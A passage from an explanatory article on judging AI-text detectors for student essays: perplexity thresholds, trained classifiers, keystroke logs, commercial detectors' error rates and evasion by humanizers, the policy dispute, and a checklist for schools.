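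The share of flags that are correct is also an average over essays far below the threshold and essays just below it. If chatbots wrote 10 per cent of the essays, 89 per cent of flags from the stricter threshold are correct. But an essay with a perplexity of 14.8, just below that threshold, has only a 74 per cent probability of being chatbot-written.

A detector's percentage score can be just as hard to interpret. Adam and colleagues point out that "50% AI" might mean that a chatbot wrote half the text, or that the detector is 50 per cent confident that a chatbot wrote all of it.

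Whether a chatbot wrote an essay is also a separate question from whether the student cheated. A student may have used a chatbot only for corrections that the school allows. A student who pays someone to write an essay has cheated, but the essay may have high perplexity.

### Adding trained classifiers and other text scores

A trained classifier can use more information than a perplexity threshold, which measures only how well the reference model predicts an essay. Yan and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on essays from a set of 4,000 by humans and 4,000 by GPT-3, all answering one of four exam questions. The first used language features from ETS's automatic scoring program and was about 95 per cent accurate. The second was a version of RoBERTa trained further on 4,800 of the essays. It misclassified only four of 1,600 test essays, two by humans and two by GPT-3, for an accuracy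 of 99.75 per cent.

That difference matters more when chatbot essays are rare. Suppose each classifier has the same error rate on chatbot and human essays, and a chatbot wrote 100 of 1,000 essays. The feature-based classifier would flag 95 essays correctly and 45 wrongly, which is no better than the looser perplexity threshold. RoBERTa would flag about 100 correctly and two wrongly.

RoBERTa's classifications come without reasons that a student could examine. Hao adds that such classifiers may become much less accurate on new questions or chatbots, while feature-based ones tend to lose less accuracy. Language features are easier to inspect, and three of them were enough for 90 per cent accuracy. But Yan and colleagues did not name the most useful features, so that test-takers could not game them, and an accused student could not check those either. Some features are also easy to fake. After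 the researchers added typing errors to GPT-3's essays, the essays' average score for grammatical errors was −0.17, almost the same as the human average of −0.18.

A single score also hides how predictability varies within an essay, which sentence-level perplexity features can capture. Hao used 400 training essays for each single-chatbot detector, and some of these detectors failed on other chatbots' essays. Individual sentence scores are easy to show to a student, but the rule that combines them is harder to explain than a cut-off. A very short essay also has too few sentences to measure their variation well.

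Comparing an essay with an altered copy can reduce the effect of subject matter. *Luminol-AIDetect* (April 2026) describes a detector that does this in four steps:

1. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if a paragraph has only one sentence.
2. It computes the perplexity of the original and the shuffled text with GPT-Neo.
3. It calculates five numbers from the two perplexities, including their sum, difference and ratio.
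4. For each number, it checks whether the value is more typical of human or machine text, and it takes a majority vote.

The idea is that shuffling disrupts machine text more than human text. If an easy subject halved perplexity both before and after shuffling, a plain threshold would flag more human texts, but three of the five numbers would stay the same because they measure relative change.

Across eight kinds of writing in the RAID collection, the detector wrongly flagged an average of 0.1 per cent of human texts and missed 3.1 per cent of machine texts. Plain log-likelihood wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent and missed 5.0 per cent. The paper swaps the meanings of the two error rates in one passage, but its tables use them in the usual way. RAID includes no student essays, and the detector missed 15.3 per cent of machine-written scientific abstracts.

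RAID results also depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. In the *SPADE* study, plain log-likelihood missed most of RAID's machine-written texts at a similar false positive rate. *Luminol-AIDetect* fits its detector to each kind of text separately, which may explain part of the difference. A school would therefore need its own human and chatbot essays to fit the detector. It would also have to save each essay's shuffled copy, because a new random shuffle during an appeal could change the score.

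### Records of the writing process

If a student edits a chatbot's essay enough, no score based on the final text can reliably identify it. Keystroke logs may still help because they record when the writer pressed each key. People pause, type in bursts, and go back to revise when they compose an essay. Copying a finished text takes less planning, so the pauses and corrections follow a different pattern.

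Hao and Fauss describe a controlled experiment in which a classifier used keystrokes to distinguish copying from composing with more than 95 per cent accuracy. In a later study of large-scale tests, accuracy was over 90 per cent. Keystrokes can also help check who typed an essay. Another classifier distinguished pairs of essays by the same person from pairs by different people, with an equal error rate of 4.7 per cent.

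A keystroke log adds more to a perplexity score than a second detector of predictable wording would, because the second detector would tend to flag the same human essays. Suppose the copying classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time in each direction, and its errors are independent of the perplexity score's. A "copying" result then multiplies the odds that a chatbot wrote the essay by 95/5, or 19. In the example with 20 chatbot essays among 1,000, this raises the probability for an essay flagged at the 1 per cent threshold from 60 to 97 per cent. A "composing" result lowers it from 60 to about 7 per cent.

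Logs that distinguish copying from composing don't always show whether a student used a chatbot. A student may be copying their own handwritten draft, or composing sentences around ideas that all came from a chatbot. The school also needs software that records the writing from the start, and students have to accept the monitoring. A teacher who receives only a finished file has no such record, though the student may have saved drafts or a version history.

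A watermark would provide more direct evidence of a chatbot's involvement. The chatbot would slightly favour certain tokens as it wrote, and a program could later look for the pattern. Hao notes that watermarking requires the developer's cooperation, that modest paraphrasing can erase the mark, and that its absence does not show that a person wrote the text.

### Commercial detectors today

The leading commercial detectors no longer rely on perplexity. GPTZero stopped using it in 2023, although Epoch AI still described the product as perplexity-based in 2026. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes Pangram as a trained neural network, and Epoch AI describes Originality.ai as a trained classifier. Good results for these products are therefore not evidence that a perplexity threshold works.

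In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by four chatbots. The texts were news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, with no student essays. The lowest AUC across chatbots and kinds of text was 0.998 for Pangram, 0.984 for Originality.ai and 0.960 for GPTZero. Only Pangram could meet a 0.5 per cent cap on false positives without losing accuracy. Chicago Booth's summary of the study, *Digital inkpot*, puts the false positive rates of all three at around 2 per cent or less.

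Training does not guarantee good results. An open-source RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.78 in the same study.

Two tests from 2026 show how much the catch rate depends on the way a student uses a chatbot. Epoch AI tested 500-word passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested scientific abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash had written or rewritten. The table shows the share of texts that each detector failed to flag, using only abstracts from 2023–25 for the second study:

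| Text | Study | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from a short request | Epoch AI | 0% | 1% |
| Written in the style of five sample passages | Epoch AI | 10% | 11% |
| New abstract written from an article | Karr and colleagues | 2.7% | 14.9% |
| Human abstract rewritten by a chatbot | Karr and colleagues | 19.9% | 51.5% |
| Chatbot abstracts disguised by a "humanizer" program | Karr and colleagues | 96.6% | 96.1% |

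The second row is relevant to schools because a student can easily supply earlier essays as style samples. The humanizer result may not hold for other humanizers, because Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught most text disguised by StealthGPT, which Karr and colleagues did not use.

False positives were rare in tests on human texts old enough to rule out chatbot use. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013–15. In a larger test by Nakajima and Mizuno, Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. But it missed many abstracts rewritten by chatbots, from 26.5 per cent in the social sciences to 45.2 per cent in the health sciences.

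A detector that misses many chatbot essays can still give reliable flags if its false positive rate is low enough. Suppose it catches 60 per cent of chatbot essays and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of human ones. If 20 of 1,000 essays were written by chatbots, it would correctly flag 12 and wrongly flag about one. The perplexity threshold in the invented example, with the same false positive rate, would correctly flag four and wrongly flag about one.

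However, one of these products may correctly flag an essay that is still the student's own work. Adam and colleagues explain that GPTZero's "AI" category includes human writing that a chatbot has polished. Karr and colleagues argue that honest students who use a chatbot for editing may therefore face a greater risk of punishment than cheats who use a humanizer. Their test probably overstates the risk for students who use a chatbot only to correct grammar, because the researchers asked Gemini to rewrite each abstract and make at least some changes.

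### The dispute over use

Liang and colleagues, who found that seven detectors wrongly flagged most of 91 TOEFL essays, caution against using detectors in education. Hao argues for regulating detectors instead of banning them, just as society makes cars safer instead of banning them because of accidents. He wants institutions to set common rules so that teachers do not improvise. He also wants institutions to compare take-home essays with supervised writing and look for other evidence, such as keystroke logs.

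The comparison with cars is imperfect because drivers accept some risk in return for a direct benefit, whereas a wrongly accused student bears most of the harm from a detector that mainly serves the school. Honest students do benefit if fewer others cheat, but that benefit is spread across everyone.

The two positions are closer than they look. Hao bases his case on standardised tests and calls accurate detection in open settings an unresolved problem. Hao and Fauss say that developers of a high-stakes detector need to specify its comparison sample, make it robust to reasonable human edits and decide what evidence would justify an accusation. A teacher who applies a GPT-2 perplexity threshold to take-home essays seldom meets any of these conditions.

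Some universities have accused students on a detector's result alone. Token Runner reports that a third of the AI cases that reached Washington State's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because there was no other evidence. The university cancelled its detector contract in February 2026. Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's detector in 2023, and Yale's teaching centre does not endorse such software.

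Removing detectors does not stop people from suspecting students, though. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied did not use detection software, but when asked to rate essays, its staff gave lower marks to those they thought a chatbot had written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. Their guesses had an AUC of only 0.70 against GPTZero's results. When staff suspected an essay, GPTZero flagged it 67.8 per cent of the time. Because about half the sample was chatbot-written, a suspicion of that quality roughly doubles the odds, raising a 10 per cent probability to about 19 per cent. This supports Hao's argument for regulation, since an informal suspicion can lower an applicant's marks without giving them a chance to respond. The small increase also means a teacher's impression adds little to a weak flag.

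### A checklist

Before approving a detector, a school should:

- ask for its false positive rate, the number of human essays behind that figure, and whether their authors, tasks and lengths match the school's own;
- test the exact version and settings on held-out human essays, including essays with any chatbot help that the rules allow, and on new essays by current chatbots;
- calculate the expected number of right and wrong flags for a year's essays, using a low base rate such as 2 per cent as well as its best guess;
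- check whether it may lawfully send students' work to an outside company;
- decide in advance what other evidence an accusation requires and how a student can challenge it.

Someone judging a flag should:

- check that the essay is long enough and of the kind for which the school set the threshold, and score it again without long quotations;
- find out how far the score is below the threshold, and what the error rates are for similar writers;
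- ask what help the student used and whether the rules allowed it;
- look at drafts, notes and version history, compare the essay with supervised writing, and ask the student to explain its argument;
- drop the accusation if the score is the only evidence.
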